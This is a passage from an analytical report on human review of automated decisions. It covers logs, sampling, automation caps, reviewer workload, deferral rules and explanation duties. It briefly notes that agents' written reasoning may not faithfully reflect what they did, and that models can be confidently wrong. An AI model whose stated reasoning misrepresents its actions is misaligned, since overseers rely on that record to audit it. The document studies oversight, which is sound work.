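Evidence that runtime checks work in practice is limited. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of engineering controls, including automated policy checks, audit logs and approval gates. Many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer evaluated them in realistic conditions. For example, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, designed a system that checks agents' actions against declared limits, pauses at set points for human approval and records what happened. They present their prototype as a demonstration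 of selected parts of the design.

### Logs and samples

A useful log records what the system proposed, what the reviewer saw and what changed as a result. The record of what the reviewer saw is easy to overlook, but auditors need it to distinguish a reviewer's mistake from a software problem. If a customer's file contained proof that she was honest, for example, an auditor needs to know whether the reviewer ignored it or the software never displayed it.

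*Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. The page still cites Article 22, which Parliament has replaced, but the advice does not depend on that article. A log of overrides alone would be inadequate, because nobody could calculate an override rate without knowing how many cases reviewers had approved. It could also encourage busy reviewers to agree, if they must write a paragraph to disagree but only click once to agree. Elsewhere, the ICO recommends logging review decisions generally, along with what reviewers considered, which avoids both problems if the organisation asks for reasons for approvals as well as overrides.

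Even a complete log of what happened, and in what order, may not show why the model produced its output. Some agents write out their reasoning as they work, but IMDA warns that this text may not be a faithful explanation of what they did.

Reviewers see only the cases that set off a trigger, so the company also has to sample the rest. The ICO advises organisations to document the sampling method, the sample size, the target accuracy and the error rate they will tolerate. Suppose the model is wrong about 1% of the accounts it clears. A random sample of 100 cleared accounts would contain one error on average, but none about 37% of the time (0.99^100). The company would need a sample of about 300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

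Checking how a model treats a small group requires an even larger sample. If recent migrants hold 5% of the accounts, a random sample of 300 will include only about 15 of theirs, too few to show whether the model treats them worse. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checking where risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Sampling some groups more heavily will distort the estimate of the overall error rate unless the company corrects for it.

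Sampling is of little use unless the company has decided what to do about a bad result. The ICO suggests switching to manual review when performance falls below the tolerated level. The company then needs enough trained staff to take over, and it may no longer have them if it automated the work to save on staff costs.

### Changes that require fresh approval

Approval applies to a system as it was when tested. Under the US guidance, validation, which tests whether a model performs as expected, generally comes before first use. A bank that urgently needs to start earlier should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Using an existing model for a new purpose also calls for further analysis. A score designed to choose which customers receive a fraud warning may be accurate enough for that purpose but too inaccurate for freezing accounts.

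IMDA recommends a fresh review when the model, its tools, or the business or legal setting changes, and when performance deteriorates. A small change to an agent's instructions might need only a light review, while a new model or greater autonomy may need a full one. Some organisations automate part of this work. Nirujan and colleagues describe designs in which software blocks an update if the new model misses a safety threshold or lacks a verifiable record of its origins.

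Changes to staffing and the order of work should go through the same change procedure as changes to software. HMRC weakened its Child Benefit safeguards by changing both, and a procedure limited to software would not have covered either change.

### Automation caps

Tiers, triggers and policy checks are ways of judging individual actions, whereas an automation cap applies whether or not anything looks wrong. Terminal 3's ceiling on the monthly transfer caps value. HMRC's limit of 50 new enquiries a week capped the number of actions. A rate limit caps speed, for example by allowing an agent a set number of calls to a tool per minute. A spending cap limits what an agent may buy or what it may cost to run.

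A computing budget limits how much processing a system may use on a task, and a limit on attempts has a similar effect. Cyber Sierra, a compliance software company, uses an agent to answer security questionnaires and other software to grade the answers. If an answer doesn't reach the pass mark within three rounds, the system stops trying. This prevents the agent from running up costs in an endless loop, but an agent can still produce a harmful answer on its first try.

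A cap on one quantity may leave another uncontrolled. An agent that may refund at most £200 at a time could still pay out £1 million in a day by issuing 5,000 refunds, so the company needs a cap on the daily total as well. It must also count the total across all its agents, because ten agents that each stay within their own limit can together pay out ten times as much as one.

A cap on speed lets the company calculate the worst case. If the model may freeze at most 20 accounts an hour and staff take six hours to notice a fault, no more than 120 customers can lose access to their money before someone intervenes.

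**The company must also decide what the system does when it reaches the limit.** It can stop, ask a person for permission to continue, or pass the remaining cases to staff. IMDA recommends that systems refuse an action by default when the person who should approve it can't be reached. This suits an agent trying to delete a database, but it can harm people whom the action would have helped. A cap on HMRC's enquiries let families keep their money, whereas a cap on DWP's automatic approvals of benefit advances would make claimants wait for a member of staff before they were paid. The default should therefore depend on whether acting wrongly or failing to act would do more harm.

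IMDA's examples describe the caps that companies installed but don't include measurements of whether they reduced errors. HMRC improved its checks at the same time as it introduced its cap, so its experience can't show whether the cap itself reduced errors. A direct test would run the same process with and without a cap and compare the wrong decisions and the delays.

Even if a cap reduced errors, it would not explain individual decisions. For example, telling a customer that the company may freeze only 400 accounts a day does not explain why it froze theirs.

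### Minutes per case

The time available for each case is the reviewers' total time divided by the number of cases. Suppose the payments company has five reviewers, each with 400 minutes a day for reviewing accounts, or 2,000 minutes in total. If the model flags 400 accounts a day, reviewers have five minutes for each account, but only thirty seconds if it flags 4,000.

The number of flags can grow tenfold without anyone deciding to weaken human review. An engineer might lower the threshold to catch more fraud, or criminals might launch a wave of attacks. The safeguard formally stays the same, since a person still approves every freeze, but the company would need 50 reviewers to keep spending five minutes on each account.

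Other safeguards use the same review time. If the company samples 40 unflagged accounts a day at five minutes each, this takes 200 minutes and leaves time for 360 flagged accounts. The EDPS also describes the four-eyes principle, under which a second person checks the first one's decision or judges the case independently. If both spend five minutes on every account, the team can handle only 200 accounts a day.

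A cap preserves scrutiny only if it limits the number of cases to what reviewers can handle. If a proper review takes five minutes and the team has no other duties, it can review 400 flagged accounts a day. A cap of 4,000 would limit the damage from a runaway system but leave only thirty seconds per account. If the company caps referrals to reviewers at 400 and lets the system freeze all the other flagged accounts automatically, reviewers can examine the referred cases properly, but nobody reviews the rest.

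When the company holds the excess cases in a queue, the backlog keeps growing. If 450 cases arrive each working day and the team completes 400, 1,000 cases are waiting after 20 days, which is two and a half days' work. During the wait, honest customers remain locked out if the company freezes accounts first, and fraudsters still have access if it doesn't. Researchers have built formal models for choosing which cases to review when time is limited, but these models don't increase the time available for review.

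Five minutes is only an example. As the EDPS points out, confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than deciding whether it shows an offence. To set a realistic figure, the company could give experienced reviewers past cases with known answers and find out when extra time stops improving their accuracy.

### Conditions for effective review

Meaningful human review takes time, but time alone is not enough. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026), prepared for its new guidance on automated decisions, refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO published the guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), as a draft for consultation in March.

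The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier academic work. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to evaluate the system's decisions, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the job, such as wanting fair outcomes. In a more detailed breakdown by Gaube and colleagues, the relevant information must be available, and reviewers must notice it and interpret it correctly. They must then have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances.

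Research on people working with machines informed both lists, but neither comes from an experiment that removed one condition at a time to see whether review got worse. IMDA's advice draws on feedback from more than 60 companies, and the US bank guidance draws on supervisors' experience and industry comments. A company can only find out whether its own reviewers meet the conditions by measuring, and each measure has a weakness.

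| Condition | Possible indicator | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can change the outcome | Share of overrides that take effect and that managers leave in place | Says little if reviewers have given up trying |
| They have the relevant information | Share of cases in which they opened the key evidence | Opening a file is not the same as reading it |
| They have enough time | Median review time, compared with the time careful reviewers need | A slow review may be an inattentive one |
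| They notice and understand errors | Share of planted errors they catch | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| They judge independently | Override rate, compared with the system's known error rate | They may override the wrong cases |
| They intend to protect the people affected | Whether they correct errors that hurt customers as often as errors that cost the company money | Requires a reliable answer for each case |

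IMDA recommends tracking review times and override rates, and treats a very short review or a low override rate as a possible sign that people are approving cases without thinking. But good reviewers would also rarely override a very accurate system, so the override rate means little until the company knows how often the system is wrong.

Suppose the model flags 400 accounts and 5% of the flags, or 20, are wrong. If reviewers overturn only four, they have missed at least 16 of the 20 errors. If they overturn 20, the override rate matches the error rate, but they may have picked the wrong accounts. If ten of the overturned flags were on honest customers and ten were on fraudsters, the reviewers caught half the errors and made ten new ones. The company therefore needs to know both the share of errors that reviewers corrected and the share of their overrides that were right.

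The true error rate is hard to find. The US guidance recommends comparing a model's outputs with what later happened, but a freeze can prevent the fraud that would have shown the freeze was justified. The company can instead have experts thoroughly investigate a random sample of cases without seeing the model's output or the first reviewer's decision. It can't simply treat its reviewers' decisions as correct, which is what DWP did in its fairness assessment.

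Planted errors avoid this problem because the company knows the answers in advance. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional dangerous items into the X-ray images that security screeners examine. It tells screeners at once whether they caught each one. The EDPS expects this to keep screeners alert but gives no trial results. The ICO's version is "mystery shopping", in which an organisation supplies misleading information to check that human review is meaningful. The company must remove planted cases before they affect a real customer, and should base them on mistakes the model has actually made, since a reviewer could catch an absurd error without reviewing the case carefully.

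A handful of planted errors is too few to judge one reviewer. If she catches eight out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for her true detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%. If the whole team catches 40 out of 50, the range narrows to roughly 66% to 90%. The team result is enough to show that some errors get missed, but the individual results are too imprecise to rank reviewers.

The company can also use the planted cases in training. The EDPS cites research in which showing people a system's failures during training reduced automation bias, so this measure has more direct support than most others on its list. The company should keep the training cases separate from the test cases, because otherwise a reviewer may score well by remembering the answers.

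## Formal models of which cases to send to limited reviewers

When a fraud model flags more accounts than a payments company's reviewers can examine, the company has to choose which ones they see. Formal models assign a cost to each mistake and each review, then calculate which cases to send to reviewers to keep the total cost as low as possible. The company has to supply these costs, some of which are hard to measure.

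### Chow's rule

Many of these models build on a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. Chow let the program leave a case unclassified for a fixed penalty. It should pass the case to a person when the expected penalty for its own error is higher than the penalty for review.

Suppose a model is wrong with probability p, an error costs L and a review costs c. Acting on the model's output costs pL on average, while review by someone who never makes mistakes costs c, so review is cheaper when pL > c, or p > c/L. If a wrong decision about an account costs €1,000 and a review costs €20, the threshold is 2%, so the system should act without review only when its output is at least 98% likely to be correct.

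According to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the rule doesn't require an accurate probability for every case. If c/L is 0.2, a system choosing between yes and no should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, answer no when it is below 20%, and send the cases in between to a reviewer. The system answers yes whether the probability is 88% or 96%, so the company mainly needs accurate probabilities near the two thresholds.

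The right threshold varies between cases. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a review cost that varies by case. A file that takes three times as long to read, and so costs €60 to review, has a threshold of 6%. If an error would cost only €100, a €20 review is worthwhile only when the risk of error is above 20%.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Chow's rule assumes that the reviewer is always right, and some recent work keeps this assumption. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) does so deliberately, to isolate the effects of the threshold and the review budget. But a real reviewer may miss the model's error, or may "correct" an output that was already right. Allowing for both gives a different formula:

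Value of review = P(model wrong) × P(reviewer corrects it) × cost of error − P(model right) × P(reviewer spoils it) × cost of error − cost of review

Suppose again that an error costs €1,000 and a review €20, and that reviewers turn 2% of correct outputs into errors. In case A, the model has a 20% chance of being wrong, but reviewers would catch only 10% of such errors, perhaps because the file lacks the evidence they need. In case B, the chance is 8%, and reviewers would catch 60% of the errors.

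| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from corrected errors | 0.20 × 0.10 × €1,000 = €20 | 0.08 × 0.60 × €1,000 = €48 |
| Loss from spoilt outputs | 0.80 × 0.02 × €1,000 = €16 | 0.92 × 0.02 × €1,000 = €18.40 |
| Cost of review | €20 | €20 |
| Net value | −€16 | +€9.60 |

Reviewing case A loses money on average, even though a company following Chow's rule would send both cases to a reviewer and one ranking cases by risk would send case A first. With these costs, review breaks even at an error risk of 6.5% if reviewers catch 60% of errors, and at 33% if they catch 10%.

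*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads documents such as invoices and bank statements, reaches the same result in a more compact form. Review is worthwhile when the model's chance of being right is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance that the output is still wrong after review. In case A, r is 19.6%, barely lower than the 20% risk without review. If r and c/L add up to 1 or more, review is never worthwhile, however doubtful the output. The paper lists how often reviewers turn correct outputs into wrong ones among the things an organisation should measure, but it contains no measurements of reviewers.

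Human review of case A would satisfy many legal and internal rules but hardly change the customer's chance of a wrong decision. The company could look for a better kind of review. If telephoning the customer raised the cost of review to €60 but let the reviewer catch 70% of errors, the review would be worth €64. If nothing raises the catch rate enough, the company should consider not automating the decision. It could, for example, leave the account open or pay for a full investigation before acting. The document paper has a similarly strict rule for whole systems, under which a system does not qualify to process documents on its own if no threshold keeps critical errors within the agreed limits, given the reviewers available.

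### The cut-off when time runs out

The value formula shows which reviews are worthwhile, but the team may not be able to do them all. Suppose 1,000 cases have a positive review value on a day when the payments company's team can handle 400. The company should rank the cases by review value and review the top 400. If the 400th has a review value of €12, that is the cut-off, and case B, at €9.60, goes unreviewed even though reviewing it would save money.

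Economists call this cut-off a shadow price, roughly the value of one more unit of a scarce resource. Because the formula already subtracts the €20 cost of each review, a positive shadow price suggests that the company would save money by hiring more reviewers at the same cost per case. When reviews vary in length, the company should compare their value per minute. A case worth €15 that takes 15 minutes is a worse use of time than three five-minute cases worth €9.60 each.

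In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove a general version of this result for people and models that share a stream of cases. If people can take 10% of the cases, they should get the 10% where their accuracy exceeds the model's by the most. This holds even when people are better at everything, so a hospital whose radiologists outperform its model on every scan should still give them the scans where the difference is largest. These may not be the scans where the model is least accurate.

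A company can also match referrals to its reviewers' capacity by changing what counts as uncertain. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that produces a set of plausible answers for each case and decides without a reviewer only when the set contains exactly one. When too many cases reach reviewers, the system raises its tolerated error rate, which shrinks the sets and reduces referrals. The number of "uncertain" cases can therefore fall even when the model's predictions are no more certain. An auditor would need to see the tolerated error rate as well as the number of referrals.

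### Ranking by review value

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, compared the two ways of ranking on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. The researchers planted errors in half the answers. One queue ranked answers by estimated risk of error. The other multiplied that risk by how easy the error would be to repair and how serious it was, then divided by the cost of review, which was the same for every answer.

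When there was capacity to review 144 answers, or 20% of the total, almost all the answers in both queues were wrong. About 43 answers in the risk queue could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 102 in the value queue. Ranking by risk left 88% of all wrong answers uncorrected, while ranking by value left 72%.

No human reviewers took part in the main test. Park and colleagues assigned a repair score to each type of error themselves and used separate rules to decide whether a repair succeeded. When they raised the inputs to the repair scores by 0.2, the advantage disappeared. The value queue also left out some kinds of error. In one run, it included nearly all the wrong numbers but none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding, because these were hard to repair. It left more severity-weighted error unreviewed than the risk ranking did. Ranking by value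 therefore makes good use of reviewers, but it leaves a growing number of cases like case A unreviewed, and these need some other treatment.

In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) studied another reason why review may be worthless, which is that a reviewer can know something the model doesn't without changing the decision. Suppose a hospital treats every patient whose chance of disease is above 50%. If the model puts a patient's chance at 60% and a radiologist's opinion raises it to 90%, the hospital will treat the patient either way. Shah and colleagues proved that the value of consulting a person equals the expected gain from the decisions that the person's opinion would change.

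They tested a ranking based on this result using 500 chest X-rays, an existing model and five radiologists, who had each read the images for five conditions. They judged each radiologist against the majority view of the other four. When missed disease and false alarms were weighted equally, consulting a radiologist on a fifth of the cases produced 16.4 extra correct decisions per 100 cases under the new ranking. Ranking by the model's uncertainty produced 14.4, and choosing cases at random produced 7.6.

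With the same radiologists and X-rays, the new ranking's advantage depended on how bad each kind of mistake was assumed to be. When a missed disease counted as five times as bad as a false alarm, the new ranking did about as well as choosing the cases closest to the treatment threshold. When a false alarm counted as five times as bad as a missed disease, hardly any opinion could change a decision, and every ranking gained almost nothing. A hospital therefore can't measure the value of its reviewers without first deciding how bad each mistake is. The calculated gain is also an upper limit, because it assumes that the hospital combines the two opinions correctly, so that a bad opinion never spoils a good output.

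### Learning to defer

The value formula requires an estimate of how well a person would do on each case. Learning to defer is a family of machine learning methods that obtain this estimate from past cases. The training data contain the correct answer to each case and usually the person's answer too. The program learns where the model and the person each tend to be wrong, and defers when the person is more likely to be right. Low confidence alone is not a reason to defer. If the model is wrong on 30% of blurred documents and people on 40%, the model should decide those cases.

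In the standard version of these methods, the person decides the case alone instead of checking the model's output. If the person does not see the output, automation bias cannot arise, but they also lose any help it would have given. The methods were not built to choose cases for someone to approve, so an organisation that uses them this way would need data on how people perform when they can see the output.

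Early models assumed a single reviewer who was always available. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) instead assigns fraud detection cases jointly among several analysts, within set workload limits. Its test used simulated analyst decisions. Real ones are expensive to collect because the usual training methods need every expert's answer on every training case. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) had the program choose which expert, if any, to consult on each training case. They matched the accuracy of the standard approach with fewer than 40% of the consultations. This makes such a system cheaper to build but doesn't reduce the reviewers' work once it is running.

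### Queues and tired reviewers

A daily limit is a simplification, because cases arrive unevenly and every case sent to a reviewer delays the cases behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) adds this delay to Chow's rule. Its system defers a case when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the cost of review plus the cost of the extra waiting. If an error costs €1,000 and a review costs €20, the system defers cases with an error probability above 2% when nobody is waiting. The threshold rises to 10% when the backlog is long enough that one more case would cause €80 worth of delay. The same benefit claim or frozen account might therefore get a human review when the backlog is short but not when it is long.

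*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a reviewer who glances at each AI draft, judges how risky it looks and decides how long to check it. A reviewer who manages their time sensibly checks a draft only if the risk exceeds θ/(κK), where θ is the value of a minute of the reviewer's time, κ is how quickly checking removes errors and K is the loss from an error that escapes. A longer queue raises θ and therefore the threshold.

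Bartolucci and Vivo compared an ordinary period with one in which risky drafts were more common. Risky drafts take longer to check and cause more repair work, so the queue lengthened. The threshold rose from a 10.6% risk of error to 32.9%. By their formula, a draft with a 50% chance of error would get about 46 minutes of checking in the ordinary period and 13 in the riskier one. The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism only requires reviewers to take account of everyone else who is waiting, not laziness or automation bias. More staff would remove it, as would an automation cap that slowed the arrival of new cases, but training reviewers to be vigilant would not.

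Missed errors also use up review capacity later. In another example from the same model, a task takes an average of 51 minutes of human time with AI and an hour by hand. Most AI tasks take half an hour, but a few return as long repair jobs that delay the tasks queued behind them. Despite the lower average, waiting times are therefore longer with AI unless staff working by hand would be busy more than about 76% of the time.

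Reviewers also get tired. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 was typical. They model a reviewer whose accuracy improves during a warm-up, then falls as cases accumulate. In one version, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. Their system counts the cases it has sent and learns to reserve the reviewer for those where a person helps most. On four image datasets, it was more accurate than earlier methods at the same level of human involvement.

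The test used simulated reviewers who tired exactly as the researchers had specified. Real people recover during breaks and find some cases more tiring than others. Still, by the value formula, if fatigue lowered the catch rate in case B from 60% to 40%, the value of the review would fall from €9.60 to minus €6.40. An organisation that measures its reviewers only when they are fresh will therefore send them too many cases late in the day.

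### Which parts of a case to check

Reviewers can save time by examining only part of each case. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation study of the main US food benefit, describes agencies in which experienced staff check cases before payment. States generally lack the staff to check them all, so a reviewer may look only at selected parts, such as a household's income. An agency then has to choose which parts to review as well as which cases.

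Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, derive a rule for this choice. An AI system first assesses every part of a case, and a person then assesses only a few. In the simplest form of the rule, the value of asking a person about one part is the product of two terms:

Value of asking = relevance × residual uncertainty

Residual uncertainty is how much the human's judgement of that part varies after allowing for what the AI's assessments already predict. If an AI always scores novelty one point higher than people do, its scores are wrong but leave no residual uncertainty, because subtracting a point gives the human score. If it gives every paper the same score while people's scores range widely, the residual uncertainty is large. Relevance is how strongly the unpredicted part of the human judgement affects the final outcome, measured by the square of its coefficient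 in a linear model. The value of asking a person about a part is its relevance multiplied by its residual variance. Suppose the coefficients are 2 for novelty and 0.5 for clarity, and the residual variances are 0.04 and 0.09. Asking about novelty then has a value of 4 × 0.04 = 0.16, and asking about clarity has a value of only 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225, even though people's views on clarity are less predictable.

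Tan and colleagues applied the rule to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They divided peer review into ten aspects, including the strength of the evidence, novelty, significance and clarity. Three inexpensive language models, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the papers on these aspects. The researchers then trained statistical models to predict each paper's average reviewer score, from 1 to 10. They measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual scores.

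The language models were poor reviewers on their own. When asked directly for a score, GPT-5-mini was off by 1.87 points on average, and it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers the conference had rejected. A statistical model trained on its ten aspect scores reduced the error to about 0.70. Human assessments of all ten aspects reduced it to 0.481.

Adding human assessments of three aspects to the AI's scores did about as well as full human review. With GPT-5-mini the error was 0.475, slightly lower than with full review. With GPT-4.1 it was within 0.004 of full review, and with Gemini, the worst of the three, within 0.013. Choosing two or three aspects at random gave errors 0.08 to 0.17 higher than the rule did. Choosing the two aspects where the AI and the human seemed most likely to disagree gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 higher. This is because some disagreements are predictable and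 others have little effect on the score.

The rule selected the same three aspects, evidence, novelty and significance, for every paper. A conference could therefore get the same result from a fixed list, and a more flexible version of the rule that chose aspects separately for each paper did slightly worse. The mathematics was useful for finding the list, which several plausible alternatives missed. But this experiment gives no support for software that decides case by case what a person should check.

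A more serious weakness in the data is that nobody asked reviewers about individual aspects. Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the "human" assessments from existing reviews, and the scores they were predicting came from the same reviews. A reviewer who has decided to reject a paper will probably criticise its evidence as well, so the extracted assessments partly reflect the score being predicted. To check this, the researchers used one reviewer's assessments to predict the average score of the others. The result was weaker but held, with three aspects closing 89% to 95% of the gap between the AI's scores alone and the AI's scores combined with all ten human assessments, compared with 94% to 98% before.

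Even then, the target is the reviewers' opinion of the paper, which may differ from its quality. Tan and colleagues do not claim that the rule saves time, since a reviewer asked about only three aspects must still read the paper. They have not tested the rule in lending or medicine.

The rule never selected ethics. Fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it, so the human assessments hardly varied, and a rule that selects for variation will miss anything that is usually fine but occasionally disastrous. An agency using such a rule on benefit claims might likewise never ask anyone to check for a rare disability that changes what a household is owed. Tan and colleagues recommend that an organisation decide in advance which aspects a person must always assess. In their data, always having a person assess ethics added one question per paper and barely affected accuracy.

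### Confident errors

Chow's rule and many of the rules based on it depend on calibration, meaning that a model is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. The confidence must also refer to the whole decision. If a system extracts ten fields from a document with 99% confidence in each, it has only about a 90% chance of reading all ten correctly, if the errors are independent. A company that compares the 99% figure with its threshold will review too few documents.

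How well a model's uncertainty identifies its errors varies greatly between systems and tasks. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes a system that sent quick AI judgements to a slower reasoning process when it was unsure. Of the 1,523 quick-judgement errors that the slower process would have corrected, the system marked 1,459 (96%) as uncertain. By contrast, *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) found that, on one multilingual benchmark, a small model's confidence was little better than chance at identifying the errors a larger model could fix.

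*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the top rating, it was right 98.3% of the time, compared with only 76.3% for Llama 405B. GPT-5.2 gave the top rating to 80% of its wrong predictions. The tests did not involve human reviewers, but an organisation that uses confidence to choose cases for human review faces the same difficulty, because a model can be wrong even when its stated confidence is high.

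Adjusting the threshold cannot solve this problem when the model is most confident about its worst mistakes. If criminals invent a fraud that looks exactly like an ordinary salary payment, the model will clear the accounts involved with high confidence, and a reviewer who starts with the least certain cases will never reach them. *PairAudit* (2026) proposes a way to include some cases the model is more certain about in the review queue without making it longer.

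### Disputed costs

The value of a review also depends on how much an error is assumed to cost, which someone has to decide. Case B is worth reviewing only if an error costs more than about €676, and case A only if it costs more than €5,000. A company that counts only its own losses from a wrongly frozen account, say €300 in complaints and lost business, would review neither. If it also counted the customer's missed rent and risk of eviction, it might review both.

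The formula also assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same. When the model recommends freezing an account, a reviewer who wrongly overrules it lets a fraudster carry on. If that mistake costs €3,000, the value of reviewing case B falls from €9.60 to minus €27.20. Neither calculation includes the interest a person may have in being heard before an organisation acts against her. An organisation could reasonably offer human review for that reason even where it corrects few errors, but it should then state that purpose openly and not count the review as a check on accuracy.

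### Unequal deferral

Deferral can also affect groups unequally. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that models tend to be less certain about groups with few examples in the training data, so these groups are sent to human reviewers more often. A loan applicant from such a group may get more careful attention or just a longer wait. The paper also notes that letting a model abstain when uncertain can widen the accuracy gap between groups, and may even reduce accuracy for the groups where it was already lowest.

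*Too Much of the Same* (2026) found a related problem in learning to defer. The researchers trained several systems on data that included 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. All the systems deferred a disproportionate share of the rarest class, and in some settings reviewers received only cases from that class. The classes were kinds of content, not groups of people. But reviewers who see almost nothing except suspected hate speech may start to expect it, which would make them more likely to condemn a harmless post.

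Deferral rates can be similar across groups, and unequal rates aren't always unfair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested software that predicts how pupils will answer questions. Its deferral rates were between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. They rose from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones, probably because older pupils get harder mathematics questions. Deferral rates alone don't show whether a difference is unfair. An organisation also needs to know how often the model is wrong about each group and whether review helps that group.

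### Random sampling

When a system acts alone, nobody checks the answer, so its estimate of its own reliability doesn't change. Saketos and colleagues' system therefore assumes the worst about each confidence level until it has enough reviewed cases. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) identifies the same problem on social media platforms, where people review only the posts that an algorithm sends them.

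Random sampling can catch the model's confident errors because it is as likely to select them as any other case. Suppose the payments company clears 10,000 accounts a day automatically, 1% of them wrongly, and spends 40 of its 400 daily reviews on a random sample. Every five days it will wrongly clear 500 accounts and find, on average, two of them. After 20 working days it will have found about eight, enough to estimate that the error rate is between 0.4% and 2%. Sampling can therefore reveal a problem with the model, but it corrects hardly any of the wrong decisions.

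Very low error rates take far longer to confirm. According to the document recognition paper, an organisation must check 2,995 independent cases without finding an error before it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. At 40 a day, that would take the company 75 working days, by which time the fraudsters may have changed their methods. Invoices from one supplier are also not independent, because a program that misreads one will probably misread the rest.

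*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) sets out when random audits can support a formal guarantee about the error rate. Every case must have the same chance of selection, the choice must not depend on hidden errors, and the organisation must set in advance a limit on how much change over time it assumes. The paper tested this with simulated audits of public transaction data. The guarantee no longer holds if a manager picks the best month to report after seeing the results, even if every audit in that month was random.

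## Formal models of what an explanation duty changes

Even a payments company that sends the right cases to its reviewers may be unable to tell a customer why it froze her account. An explanation duty could change that in three ways. The company might switch to a simpler fraud model whose decisions are easier to explain. It might keep the model but stop freezing accounts on grounds it can't defend, such as a customer's postcode. Or it might keep both the model and the grounds, but give reasons that let customers and auditors find and challenge its mistakes.

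The company could also ignore the duty, keep the old model and give plausible-sounding explanations for its decisions, or make the model harder to inspect. Economists and computer scientists have analysed these choices mathematically.

The simplest reason a firm might ignore an explanation duty is that complying costs more than the expected penalty. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) considers a firm that uses an algorithm to choose which customers to target. It estimates that complying with the GDPR's right to explanation would cost the firm $2.3 million, against an expected penalty of $2 million for ignoring it. A firm that cared only about these two sums would neither simplify its model nor drop any decisions. But raising the expected penalty by just over 15% would reverse the incentive, and the AI Act has since introduced larger fines. If firms like this one complied widely under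 the old fines, they must have cared about something the calculation left out, such as their reputation.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) examines an earlier choice, whether a provider pays a fee to enter a regulated market. A well-designed rule makes entry unprofitable for providers that don't meet its requirements, so they stay out without a ban. Under a badly designed rule, a provider may evade the requirements by combining different kinds of evidence. The analysis covers AI regulation in general. It assumes that providers act rationally, and providers that entered despite an expected loss would undermine it.

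### Simple models or targeted audits

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask whether a regulator should restrict lenders to models simple enough to read in full. In their setup, the lender wants to predict repayment accurately, and the regulator wants both accuracy and a smaller gap between the scores of majority and minority applicants. The lender's model is too complex for the regulator to understand in full, so she sees only a summary of how the scores vary with a few variables. She can dictate the weights in that summary, and the lender chooses everything else.

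In one hiring example, a manager scores applicants on whether they have a degree and whether their CV has gaps. If the company examines only how degrees affect the score, the manager can still penalise gaps, which may be more common among women.

A regulator who allows only fully transparent models controls everything but sacrifices accuracy. One who allows complex models and constrains the summary keeps most of the accuracy but loses some control. Blattner and colleagues prove that, when the two sides want different scores for the same applicants, the complex model is better for the regulator if:

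Part of the disagreement that the summary misses < part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple model misses

Both sides of the inequality are average squared errors. Requiring simple models therefore makes sense only if the disagreement between lender and regulator is harder to describe than the regulator's ideal model.

The same mathematics can be used to work out what an audit should examine. A general-purpose explanation covers the variables that account for most of the variation in scores, while a targeted audit covers those that best predict the disagreement. For a regulator worried about a racial gap, these are the variables most closely related to race, even if they reveal little about repayment.

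The researchers tested this on the credit files of about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. Their complex model combined many small decision trees and used 518 variables. Their simple model was a linear regression on five variables, and each audit summary also used five. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and treated an applicant as approved if her predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%.

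| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Average score gap (percentage points) | Squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, unconstrained | 4.55 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general-purpose explanation | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
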